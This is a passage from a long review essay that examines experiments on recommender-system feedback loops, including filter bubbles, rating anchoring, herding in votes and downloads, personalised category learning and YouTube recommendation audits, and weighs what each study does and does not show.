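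The trade-off would lose Spotify subscribers only if personalisation narrowed what people hear and that narrowing made them leave. The podcast experiment supports the first step, with the reservations above, but nobody has tested the second. The extra streams came largely from users who would otherwise have heard no podcasts, and a music listener who discovers one podcast has not obviously lost any breadth. The clearest estimate of lost variety concerns people who would have listened to podcasts anyway. Averaged over everyone in the experiment, entropy rose by 21.16 per cent, because a person who streams nothing scores zero.

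### Film viewers who followed recommendations

MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, had a feedback loop because users' ratings shaped their later recommendations. Nguyen, Hui, Harper and colleagues used the site's records in *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), and measured how similar films were by the descriptive tags users had attached to them. The films the site recommended to a person became slightly more alike over time.

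People who watched what the site recommended nevertheless narrowed their viewing less than people who did not, and they gave their films higher ratings. Nguyen explains in *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, a blog post about the study, that these findings come from comparing each group with itself over time and with the other group.

Watching recommended films cannot have directly narrowed the range of films watched by people who ignored the recommendations. Perhaps viewers' choices narrow anyway as they work out what they like. If so, a study that tracks only a recommender's users will overstate how much the recommender narrows their choices.

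It is less clear whether the recommendations helped, because people chose for themselves whether to follow them. People who are curious about many things may be more willing to try a suggestion and also less likely to settle into one genre. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommender can slow a narrowing that would happen without it, but they do not establish that it does.

### Why news readers narrowed and shoppers did not

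Randomized experiments on recommendations have also produced opposite results. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a trial of more than 20 weeks on the homepage of a major German news outlet. The control version showed articles in the order a human editor had chosen. The treatment version kept the first three articles the same, but an algorithm could fill the fourth place with the remaining article it predicted the reader was most likely to click. It based this prediction on what all readers were clicking at the time and on the reader's own past clicks in each news category.

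Clicks on the fourth place rose by about 4 per cent on average, but the algorithm's performance depended on how much personal data it had. With little data it did worse than the editor, and for readers with about 50 visits it did 18.5 per cent better. When a coding error cut off new personal data for a week, clicks fell below the editor's level. The system had to keep learning to hold its advantage, so this experiment tested a running feedback loop, unlike the Spotify experiment.

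Claussen and colleagues measured individual diversity with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares the share of a reader's clicks in each category and adds up the results. The index is 0.25 for someone who divides their clicks equally among four categories and 1 for someone who reads only one. On average, the algorithm concentrated readers' clicks. The effect appeared after a delay and grew as people made more visits, as expected if the loop was reinforcing early choices. The effect was larger for readers whose habits were already narrow.

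The retail evidence comes from a two-week randomised experiment at a large North American retailer with over a million users (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017, *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*). The recommender used collaborative filtering ("customers who bought this also bought"). It had a neutral to positive effect on individual diversity but reduced aggregate diversity. Lee and Hosanagar explain in an earlier conference paper that shoppers discovered a greater variety of products, but the recommender sent them all to the same popular titles. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had shown in 2009 that individual diversity could rise while aggregate diversity fell.

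| Study | Compared with | Basis of the recommendations | Variety counted by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claussen and colleagues | An editor's choice of articles | Mainly the reader's own past clicks | News category | Individual diversity fell |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Other customers' behaviour | Product | Individual diversity held steady or rose; aggregate diversity fell |
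| Holtz and colleagues | Favourites of the user's demographic group | The user's own music listening | Podcast category | Individual diversity fell; aggregate diversity rose |

The findings differ partly because the studies measure diversity differently. If a shopper buys three cake tins of different makes instead of one, she has bought a greater variety of products, but a count by category would not show the change. Measurement cannot explain the whole difference, though, because Holtz and colleagues also looked at how streams were spread over individual podcasts, much as Lee and Hosanagar did with products, and still found that aggregate diversity rose.

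Differences between the algorithms are more consistent with the results. A system that learns from the categories a person clicks on tends to keep recommending those categories. Collaborative filtering can lead people to new ones, but it needs many purchases before it can link one product to another, which favours products that already sell well. Claussen and colleagues' algorithm used both kinds of data, and they attribute the narrowing mainly to the personal data.

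The settings also differ, most importantly in what each recommender replaced. An editor deliberately mixes the subjects on a page, so an algorithm that replaces one of the articles with another on the reader's favourite subject will usually reduce the variety. A shopper with no recommendations sees mostly what she searched for, so almost any suggestion adds variety. The news trial also ran ten times as long, which gave narrowing more time to appear. Because all these differences occurred together, the experiments cannot show how much each one contributed. Separating them would require running both kinds of algorithm on the same site, against the same alternative, and measuring variety both ways.

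### A sleep reminder that raised late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an intervention whose effects lasted for weeks while the recommender kept learning from users, unlike the Spotify experiment, where the recommender could not learn from participants and the effects faded. One of China's largest short-video platforms had asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

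Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. With the boost, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group saw a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the control group. Late-night use went *up* by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the majority who never saw a reminder. Late-night use was still 6.9 per cent higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after it. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks.

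The researchers attribute this to the recommender underestimating how much some users liked celebrity and related videos. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminders made it explore, and users' responses led it to change their feeds.

A simplified version of their model shows how this could work. Suppose 60 per cent music would suit Maya best, but her app's estimate is 20 per cent, so that is what it gives her. New behaviour moves the estimate to

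new estimate = (1 − ω) × 0.2 + ω × 0.6

where ω is the weight of the new evidence relative to the old. The model also assumes that changing a feed has costs, so the platform ignores small revisions, say those under 10 percentage points. With little music in the feed, ω might be 0.1. The estimate moves to 24 per cent and the app changes nothing, which Luo and colleagues call an "inaction zone". If a temporary boost produces enough evidence to raise ω to 0.5, the estimate jumps to 40 per cent and the app adopts it. When the boost ends, Maya keeps the new feed. It suits her better and she watches more, although her tastes have not changed at all.

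A feedback loop can thus keep giving a person recommendations that suit them poorly, and an outside intervention can improve the match. This account of feedback is more hopeful than that of the runaway models, but the people in this experiment were losing sleep, so a better match may harm users even as it increases engagement.

The effect on late-night use is well supported. The groups were alike before the campaign, and use did not change among people who never opened the app at night. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers could not observe what the recommender had learned and had to infer it from the feeds. Some evidence supports it. The categories that gained the largest share of recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing, and the change outlasted the boost. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did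 not change.

Other details fit the model less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommended videos was only 0.58 per cent higher in relative terms over the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for games was 3.89 per cent higher, up from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of the feed. The model also predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

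One boosted clip per person also gives the recommender very little data to learn from when it serves each user about 400 videos a day. If the reminder worked only through people who saw it, it raised their late-night use by 93 per cent during the campaign, which is a large effect for one short video. The reminder may have kept some people up in some other way, and the recommender may then have learned from their extra night-time viewing. Effects can also persist because of users' own lasting choices, such as the accounts people followed during a 2023 experiment on X. A direct test would exclude the campaign week's data from the recommender's training for half of the treated users and check whether their extra viewing disappeared.

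## Displayed ratings and early votes: how a first signal carries forward

Many services show a number beside each item, such as a predicted rating, an average star rating or a count of likes. The number can affect how people respond to the item, and the service then learns from those responses. One form of this influence is anchoring, in which a number that people see before making a judgement pulls the judgement towards it. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The number on the wheel affected the estimates, even though everyone knew it had come from the wheel.

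### Ratings drift towards the number on the screen

Cosley and colleagues (2003) looked for anchoring in film ratings. According to *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), people mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they re-rated films without seeing a prediction, but their ratings tended to shift in the same direction as a displayed "prediction" set one point above or below the original. They could, however, detect systems that manipulated predictions.

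These people were rating from memory, so the displayed rating may have filled gaps in what they remembered. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory experiments in which participants rated material straight after seeing it.

In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw an invented prediction of how they would rate it, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, the average rating was 3.48 with the high number and 2.78 with the low one, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. When the prediction appeared only after the episode, the averages were similar to those of people who saw it beforehand, at 3.43 and 2.88. A number shown after the episode could not have affected how much people enjoyed watching it, so anchoring can change people's ratings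 without changing their enjoyment.

For participants who read that the system was at an early stage and its prediction tentative, the gap was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the recommender seems as well as to the rating it predicts. But each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

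The next experiment used a working recommender to choose a television programme for each of 197 people. The researchers showed its predicted rating unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points or hid it. Ratings were 0.52 points (0.53 s.d.) higher with the raised prediction than with the lowered one. The unchanged prediction had no detectable effect. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of shift, about twice the 0.17 in the television experiment. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear.

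Participants gave all these ratings immediately after the programme or joke, so the experiments cannot show whether anyone still had a higher opinion of the sitcom a week later. The ratings, however, can stay in a recommender's records for years.

### How a shifted rating seems to confirm the prediction

Suppose Maya watches a cookery series that she would give 3 stars if she saw no number. Her app wrongly predicts 4 and displays it. With a pull of 0.35, as in the joke experiment, she gives

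3 + 0.35 × (4 − 3) = 3.35

The app's prediction was a full point too high, but it appears to be off by only 0.65 because her rating was inflated. That rating then enters the training data.

Anchoring slows the correction of the mistake but does not stop it. Suppose the app moves its estimate halfway towards each new rating, and the viewers after Maya share her taste exactly. After three ratings, the estimate has fallen from 4 to 3.31, whereas without anchoring it would have fallen to 3.13.

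The result is worse if the app always displays one point more than it predicts. Its estimate then settles at about 3.54, because viewers see 4.54 and respond with 3 + 0.35 × 1.54, which is also about 3.54. The app's hidden predictions now match viewers' ratings, but both are about half a point too high.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that removing the pull after ratings are collected works poorly, probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. The paper recommends avoiding the bias when collecting ratings, and some screen designs reduced it more than others in its laboratory experiments.

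### A random first vote and eight music charts

Many social feeds display vote or like totals, though most do not display a predicted rating. These totals summarise what other people did, and everyone who arrives later can see them.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested whether an early vote changes later ones. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Without randomisation, a comment's early and later up-votes might both simply reflect its quality.

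An artificial up-vote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average (The Living Library, *Social Influence Bias*), but readers corrected the score after an artificial down-vote. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, describes the general result in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends partly on where it started.

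Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a mixture of changed opinions and greater turnout, on a site where people were already inclined to vote up. If an early vote draws in more voters, and most of them vote up, a comment's score can rise without anyone coming to like it more.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether such differences could send a whole market in different directions. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

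Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing a song's share of downloads across worlds. If a song took 1 per cent of downloads in one world, 2 per cent in another and 6 per cent in a third, the differences between pairs would be 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, an average of 3.3. Shares would differ somewhat by chance even if participants could not see what others had downloaded. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the participants who saw no download counts into two random groups and compared them.

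A song's success varied more between the eight worlds than between these random groups. Downloads were also more unequal in each world than among people choosing independently. The best songs (judged by their success among independent participants) rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers recruited so many people partly to let each world reach a reasonably steady state, so the differences were more than brief early fluctuations.

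One version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the other listed them from most to least downloaded. The ordered list made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a stronger social signal, but songs at the top of a list also get more attention because of their position. The distinction hardly matters for a feed, since ranking popular items first combines both effects.

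### When the crowd corrects itself

The result was different for film rentals. *Culling the Herd* describes a 24-week experiment, begun in July 2012, in which researchers manipulated the numbers of likes shown on a menu from which 22,043 people leased films. Moving a film up one rank raised its weekly sales by 4 per cent on average, but the manipulation made no significant difference to how films did in the long run.

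The films' reputations may explain the contrast with the music experiment. People could already have heard about a film from friends or reviewers, and they paid between $1.30 and $5.20 for it. Nobody had heard of the songs, so the download count was almost their only guide. If reputation explains the contrast, early signals should matter most for new and obscure items, but neither experiment varied how well known the items were.

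An early up-vote on a comment influences everyone who later reads it, but those readers have their own tastes and any of them can correct the score. Maya's early clicks mainly affect her own feed, and only she can correct them, by choosing from what the app shows her. The music charts therefore do not show how one user's early choices affect a personalised feed.

Crowd ratings are also less useful when people's tastes differ, but personalisation can help. In an online experiment, *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) compared products whose quality everyone agreed on with products that suited different tastes. Ratings steered people to the better product in the first case but did not improve their choices in the second. Algorithmic recommendations and ratings filtered by taste did help. The model in a later version (2026) implies that where tastes differ, ordinary ratings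 can leave consumers worse off than having no ratings, by persuading them to switch to the wrong product or buy nothing.

### What people expect of films they have not seen

Votes, ratings and downloads are behaviour, but Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, asked people directly what they believed. Their experiment ran on MovieLens for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

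For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equal groups:

- **Recommendation:** the site could recommend these films, and it asked users about some of them.
- **Exposure only:** the site asked about some of these films but never recommended them.
- **Control:** the site did neither.

The exposure group was necessary because asking about a film draws attention to it. The questions showed only a title and poster. Users predicted how they would rate the film, from 0.5 to 5 stars, and said how certain they were. For some films, they answered again at the next survey, whether or not the site had recommended the film in the meantime.

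Recommendations clearly changed what people watched. The experiment randomised films in sets of three with similar predicted ratings. In sets where the site had asked about or recommended at least one film, users reported watching about 3.2 per cent of the recommendation films, compared with 1.4 per cent of the exposure films and 1.2 per cent of the control films.

The effect on belief was much weaker. On average, a recommendation did not move people's expectations towards the site's prediction or make them more certain. It had these effects only when people had been very unsure beforehand. At the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction and reduced uncertainty by about 2 per cent of the scale.

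Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations change beliefs, which then guide viewing, but the measured changes in belief seem too small to explain much of the extra viewing. In their data, an extra star of expected quality is associated with about one percentage point more viewing, and going from the highest to the lowest uncertainty with about three. Together, the shifts described above would add roughly 0.1 points to viewing, while recommendation added 1.8 points beyond the effect of exposure. Aridor and colleagues note that their test is conservative, because people strongly persuaded by a recommendation may have watched the film before the second survey and so dropped out of the comparison.

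Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2 per cent. People who opened the page moved about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. This was a larger shift, but they had chosen to read the page and may have been more open to persuasion.

The study mostly did not test the longer-term loop. The site re-sorted its recommendations as users returned, but only within a fixed pool of films. People were more certain about films similar to ones they had already watched, but recommendations alone produced no detectable spillover to similar films. If beliefs about films carry forward, watching a film seems a more likely route than seeing it recommended.

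*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, finds that the effect through beliefs is strongest among less experienced consumers. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes further data the researchers collected through a row of questions on the site's home page from March 2023 to May 2024. The public dataset includes the questions people ignored as well as those they answered, so others can check whether the people who reply are unusual.

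### Why political beliefs are harder

Beliefs about films are easy to measure because people can express them as a single number and check them by watching the film. On average, MovieLens users' expectations matched the ratings they gave after watching, and their errors were larger when they had said they were unsure. Beliefs about immigration or taxation are harder to measure because they have many parts, and no single later experience settles whether they were right. People may also answer political questions out of party loyalty, whereas MovieLens users had little reason to mislead a free, non-commercial site that recommended films to them.

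Beliefs about unseen films should also be easier to change than political beliefs. Someone who has seen only a film's poster has little information and no opinion to defend, and the site's prediction is direct evidence of whether they will like the film. A political post's high place in a feed is no evidence that the post is true, and its reader may have held an opinion on the subject for decades. But a feed can show posts on the same political theme every day for years, so political beliefs could still shift more than the small amounts seen on MovieLens.

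## A laboratory test of personalised learning and false confidence

In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) tested whether a system that learns from people's early choices leaves them with false beliefs. Participants learned categories of invented "aliens", and a program modelled on YouTube's recommender chose which aliens some participants saw. Nobody could have held an opinion about the aliens beforehand, whereas MovieLens users had at least a title and a poster to help them predict how much they would like a film. Every answer was either right or wrong, so the researchers could identify false beliefs.

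The aliens belonged to eight categories and had six features, including brightness, curvature and the radius of a circle. Participants clicked on grey boxes to reveal the features. After 128 learning trials, they sorted new aliens into categories and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Dolan (2025) reports in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* that the researchers recruited 343 people online and analysed data from 200. Half of the 200 learned a "ring" of categories, arranged in a circle of similarity, and half learned a "cluster" arrangement with no regular pattern. Each half contained five groups of 20.

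### How the program chose the next alien

For each participant, the program estimated the chance that the person would uncover each of six features. Each estimate began as a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each trial, the first number in the distribution rose by one if the participant had uncovered the feature, and the second rose by one if not. The estimate was the first number divided by the sum of both, so it started at 0.5.

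Suppose that in ten trials a participant uncovers brightness nine times and curvature three times. Brightness then has a Beta(10,2) distribution, which gives an estimate of 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, and curvature has Beta(4,8), which gives 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33. Maya's video app used the same rule to estimate her click rates. Early choices change the estimates most. The first click moves an estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, while a click on the hundredth trial moves it by less than 0.01.

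The program then used the estimates to choose an alien:

1. It scored each of 32 aliens by the share of the six features it expected the participant to uncover. An alien with a score of 0.8 should attract about 4.8 clicks.
2. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest scores.
3. It drew one of the 12 at random, with chances in proportion to their scores, so an alien scoring 0.8 was twice as likely to appear as one scoring 0.4.
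4. It recorded which features the participant uncovered, updated the six estimates and started again.

The score in the first step is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x·Bu))

where u is the list of six estimates, x is the list of the alien's feature values, and B is a table of weights that links the two. The researchers set the weights by fitting the formula to the clicks of people who had studied the aliens without a recommender. The weights then stayed fixed, so the program kept learning about each participant but never retrained its general model.

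This design favours narrow exposure from the start. On each trial, 20 of the 32 aliens had no chance of appearing, and the same 12 stayed on the shortlist until the estimates changed enough to reorder the scores. With an average of four aliens per category, a shortlist could leave out several categories. Even a participant who clicked on everything equally might have seen a limited selection. Real platforms, by contrast, deliberately mix in some unfamiliar material.

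### Fewer categories and fewer clicks

The control group saw all eight categories equally often and was told to uncover every feature. The active learners chose which categories to study and which features to uncover. In the three personalised groups, which Bahg and colleagues label PR, PP and PA, the program chose the aliens. In the PP group it also uncovered the features in a set order, starting with the one the participant had looked at most often.

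All three personalised groups saw a less varied mix of categories than the control group, as measured by Shannon entropy. Of the 120 people in these groups, 109 never saw at least one of the eight categories. Every active learner saw all eight, and their mix was almost as even as the control group's.

The personalised participants also looked at a narrower range of features, especially in the PP and PA groups. The active learners are a fairer comparison for this than the control group, whose instructions guaranteed the highest possible entropy. The active learners could have ignored most of the features but looked at all six fairly evenly, so people choosing for themselves did not narrow their attention nearly as much in this task.

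Some of the narrowing in the PP group may come from the order in which the features appeared. Participants outside the control group tended to uncover either all six features or only one. A PP participant who stopped after one would always see the feature already at the top of the list. The program would then raise its estimate of their preference for that feature again, even if they only wanted to move on.

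The program was designed to maximise clicks, yet Dolan reports that participants in the personalised group uncovered substantially fewer features than either of the other groups, and fewer still as the learning phase went on. In this experiment, exposure narrowed and engagement fell. Participants may have needed fewer clicks to recognise aliens they had seen many times. The weights came from people who were choosing their own categories, so they may also have predicted the personalised group's behaviour poorly.

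### Consistent mistakes

Bahg and colleagues measured learning by calculating how far each participant's category choices for the test aliens were from a perfect set of answers. They compared each group with the control group using Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the results if the group did worse than the control group by their probability if there was no difference. A factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if the group did worse, and a factor of 0.25 means that they are four times as probable if there was no difference. The table converts the researchers' logarithms into ordinary numbers.

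| Group compared with control | Ring: distance from perfect answers | Ring: share correct | Cluster: distance from perfect answers | Cluster: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 10.7 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| PP | 5.6 | 1.7 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| PA | 3.7 | 1.4 | 29.5 | 10.2 |
| Active learners | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The evidence that personalisation distorted learning is moderate to strong on the distance measure, but in the ring arrangement it is weak on simple accuracy. The two can differ because the distance measure gives more weight to consistent mistakes. For example, a participant who misplaces four out of ten aliens from one category is 60 per cent correct wherever the four go. The distance is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 if all four go into the same wrong category, but √(4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 4.5 if they go into four different ones. The gap between the two measures suggests that personalised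 learners tended to make the same mistakes repeatedly.

Another test gave less support. Participants used a slider to judge whether two aliens came from the same category, and the researchers compared the map of categories derived from these judgements with the true one. Most comparisons were inconclusive, and in the cluster arrangement the evidence favoured no difference between the PP and control groups.

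Some of the errors were also unavoidable, since nobody can learn what a category looks like without seeing any of its members. Participants could still have noticed that an alien looked unfamiliar and chosen a label that had not come up during learning. According to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*, they rarely did so and usually put the alien into a category they already knew.

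### Confidence about categories they had never seen

Participants whose learning was personalised often gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers, particularly for aliens from categories they had rarely or never seen. Their confidence in wrong answers tended to be higher when they had learned almost nothing about that kind of alien. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, which looks for trends after the data have been collected, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

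In an earlier conference abstract on the project, *The effects of personalization on category learning*, Bahg, Day and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of attention to their data and suggested a possible explanation, which is that learners may assume that whatever they have not seen resembles what they have seen. For example, a participant checks two of an unfamiliar alien's six features and finds that both match category 2. If she assumes that the other four match too, the alien will seem to fit the category perfectly. She may also know of only five categories, so she has fewer alternatives to consider and less reason to hesitate.

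Neither explanation requires vanity or a wish to be right. An earlier simulation, reported in *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, produced a similar result with an artificial learner designed only to classify things correctly. When an algorithm controlled what it learned from, the learner formed distorted categories and was more confident than its accuracy justified.

Dolan writes that the participants did not know how much the algorithm had hidden from them. Telling people about filtering may affect their confidence. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng (2026) showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a summary of all reviews or as a selection filtered by preference. Those given the second description were less confident in their decisions, which the researchers attribute to scepticism about what was missing. But only the description differed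 between the groups, and people can become less confident in general without knowing which answers to doubt. A direct test would be to warn half of the participants in the alien-learning task about the filtering and see whether they lost confidence mainly in their wrong answers.

### Exclusions and a missing comparison

The study recruited 343 people but analysed only 200, which is a concern. Dolan attributes the difference to incomplete sessions and data that failed quality checks. If people in the personalised groups gave up more often because they were bored of seeing similar aliens, those who remained would no longer be comparable with the control group. The final groups had 20 people each, but that does not rule out uneven dropout.

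The loss may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers also tested a third arrangement of categories, reported only in their supplement. If that arrangement also had five groups of 20, and the 343 recruits included them, poor or incomplete data would account for only 43 people. In the third arrangement, pairs of categories were so similar that even the control group kept confusing them. The Bayes factors for the distance measure were between 0.3 and 0.4, which slightly favour no effect of personalisation. The researchers' explanation that the task was too hard is reasonable, but the effect still appeared in only two of the three arrangements they tried.

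Timing is another weakness. The program's weights came from the active learners' clicks, so the personalised groups apparently took part after at least some active learners had finished. People who join an online study in different weeks can differ, and random assignment does not balance those differences.

The design also doesn't show whether the feedback loop caused the errors or whether any narrow selection would have done the same. Researchers could test this by adding a group in which each person sees the exact sequence of aliens that the program created for someone else. If these people made the same mistakes with the same confidence, the narrow selection would explain the errors, but if they did better, the program's responses to each learner's own choices would matter too.

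Such a group would also help explain why active learners did well. They saw more categories than the personalised groups, but unlike those groups, they also controlled what they studied. Markant and Gureckis found in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* that people generally learn categories faster when they choose their own examples.

### How a learner can mislead itself

People can form false beliefs through selective attention without any recommender. Braunlich and Love (2021), in *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, developed a model in which a learner's beliefs determine what it looks at, and what it sees then changes its beliefs. Before checking a feature, the learner estimates how much this would improve its decision and subtracts a penalty for looking.

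In the simulations, a correct answer earned 100 points and each check deducted 10. A learner who is 70 per cent sure of an answer expects 70 points. If checking the alien's curvature would raise the chance of being right to 85 per cent, the expected net gain is 15 − 10 = 5 points, so the learner checks it. But if the learner has found that brightness alone gives the right answer 92 per cent of the time, another check can add at most 8 points, which is less than the 10 it deducts. The learner stops checking curvature and never discovers that curvature alone would have given the right answer every time.

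Believing that brightness is the best guide therefore keeps the learner from seeing the evidence against that belief. Braunlich and Love's model can escape this trap with a bonus for checking rarely sampled features. Without enough exploration, the learner's beliefs can stay systematically wrong, even though each decision to stop looking was sensible given what the learner knew. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) also describes people learning categories poorly because they explore too little.

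Selective attention can also help learning. In another of Braunlich and Love's simulations, one feature out of 100 perfectly predicted the category and the other 99 were random. A learner that checked at most five features per trial quickly found the useful one and learned better than a version that checked all 100. Lower entropy in the alien experiment was therefore worrying only because it came with more errors and unjustified confidence.

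A recommender adds a second layer of selection to the learner's own, and the learner cannot easily undo it. Someone who has been ignoring curvature can look at it on the next trial, but if the program never shows category 6, they cannot choose to study it and may not know it exists. The active learners' results suggest that learners' own selective attention did little damage by itself in this task.

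### Forming a belief and hardening one

The results support a limited claim about first beliefs. People who know nothing about a subject, and who learn about it only from a selection based on their early behaviour, can form wrong ideas and hold them too confidently. Bahg and colleagues write that personalisation "can contribute to the development of initial biases in one's belief system". An everyday equivalent would be someone who learns about foreign cinema only through one streaming service and assumes its suggestions are representative.

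Unlike most people, however, the participants could not ask a friend, read a book or come across category 6 by accident. They also had a task to complete, whereas people scrolling through a feed are often not trying to learn anything. Finally, the participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another. Someone with a stake in the answer might defend a mistake more stubbornly or check the answer more carefully, but the experiment could not show which because it was designed to exclude such motives.

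The experiment also cannot show that a feedback loop hardens an existing belief, because participants began with no beliefs about the aliens. A rating of 9 out of 10 shows that someone feels sure after the learning phase, but not that they would resist correction. They might change their mind after seeing a few members of the missing category. To test for hardening, researchers would need to measure a belief, personalise what people see, then measure the belief again and offer evidence against it.

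*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured people's beliefs before and after they received recommendations from an AI system rather than a feed, collecting 60,252 pairs of beliefs. When a recommendation confirmed an extreme belief, the belief barely moved, perhaps because someone who is already 95 per cent sure has little room to become surer. Recommendations that contradicted extreme beliefs produced larger changes, so these people were still open to correction. The experiment did not test what happens when people's responses shape the recommendations that follow.

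Most people already have views on politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that imitated YouTube, in which more partisan video recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes.

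## YouTube: what is recommended, and whether it changes opinions

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu and colleagues distinguish filter bubbles from rabbit holes, which people often confuse. In a filter bubble, recommendations stay on the viewer's side of politics. In a rabbit hole, they also become more extreme as the viewer keeps watching, which is what Tufekci described. Researchers can look for either one by recording recommendations. Testing whether the videos change opinions requires a different kind of study, which few researchers have attempted.

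### Accounts with one-sided histories

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded the puppet's YouTube homepage, then started it on a randomly chosen political video and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times, as autoplay would. Because they controlled every choice the puppets made, systematic differences between the groups came from YouTube's response to the puppets' viewing histories.

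To place a video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

A video with 30 left-wing follows and 90 right-wing ones scores (90 − 30) ÷ 120 = +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos at +0.6 or above count as very right.

Homepages reflected the bots' histories. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 per cent of very-right bots and a very-left video for 58.0 per cent of very-left bots. The first eight recommendations were more mixed. About 23 per cent of those shown to very-left bots leaned right, and about 14 per cent of those shown to very-right bots leaned left.

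The "up next" trails gave less support to the rabbit-hole idea. Very-right bots encountered 70 per cent more very-right videos at the first recommendation than at the starting point, and 37 per cent more at the twentieth, so the increase did not grow steadily. Very-left bots saw no lasting increase. The average slant of the very-right videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, but that average excludes every video below 0.6, so it had little room to move.

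Bots also encountered channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic, although none of these channels had been used to train the bots. The list was broad, and included "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" channels as well as "QAnon" ones. The channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then fell, but 36 per cent of the bots encountered at least one. A small chance at each step can produce a figure this high over a whole trail, since a 2 per cent chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one encounter (1 − 0.98²⁰).

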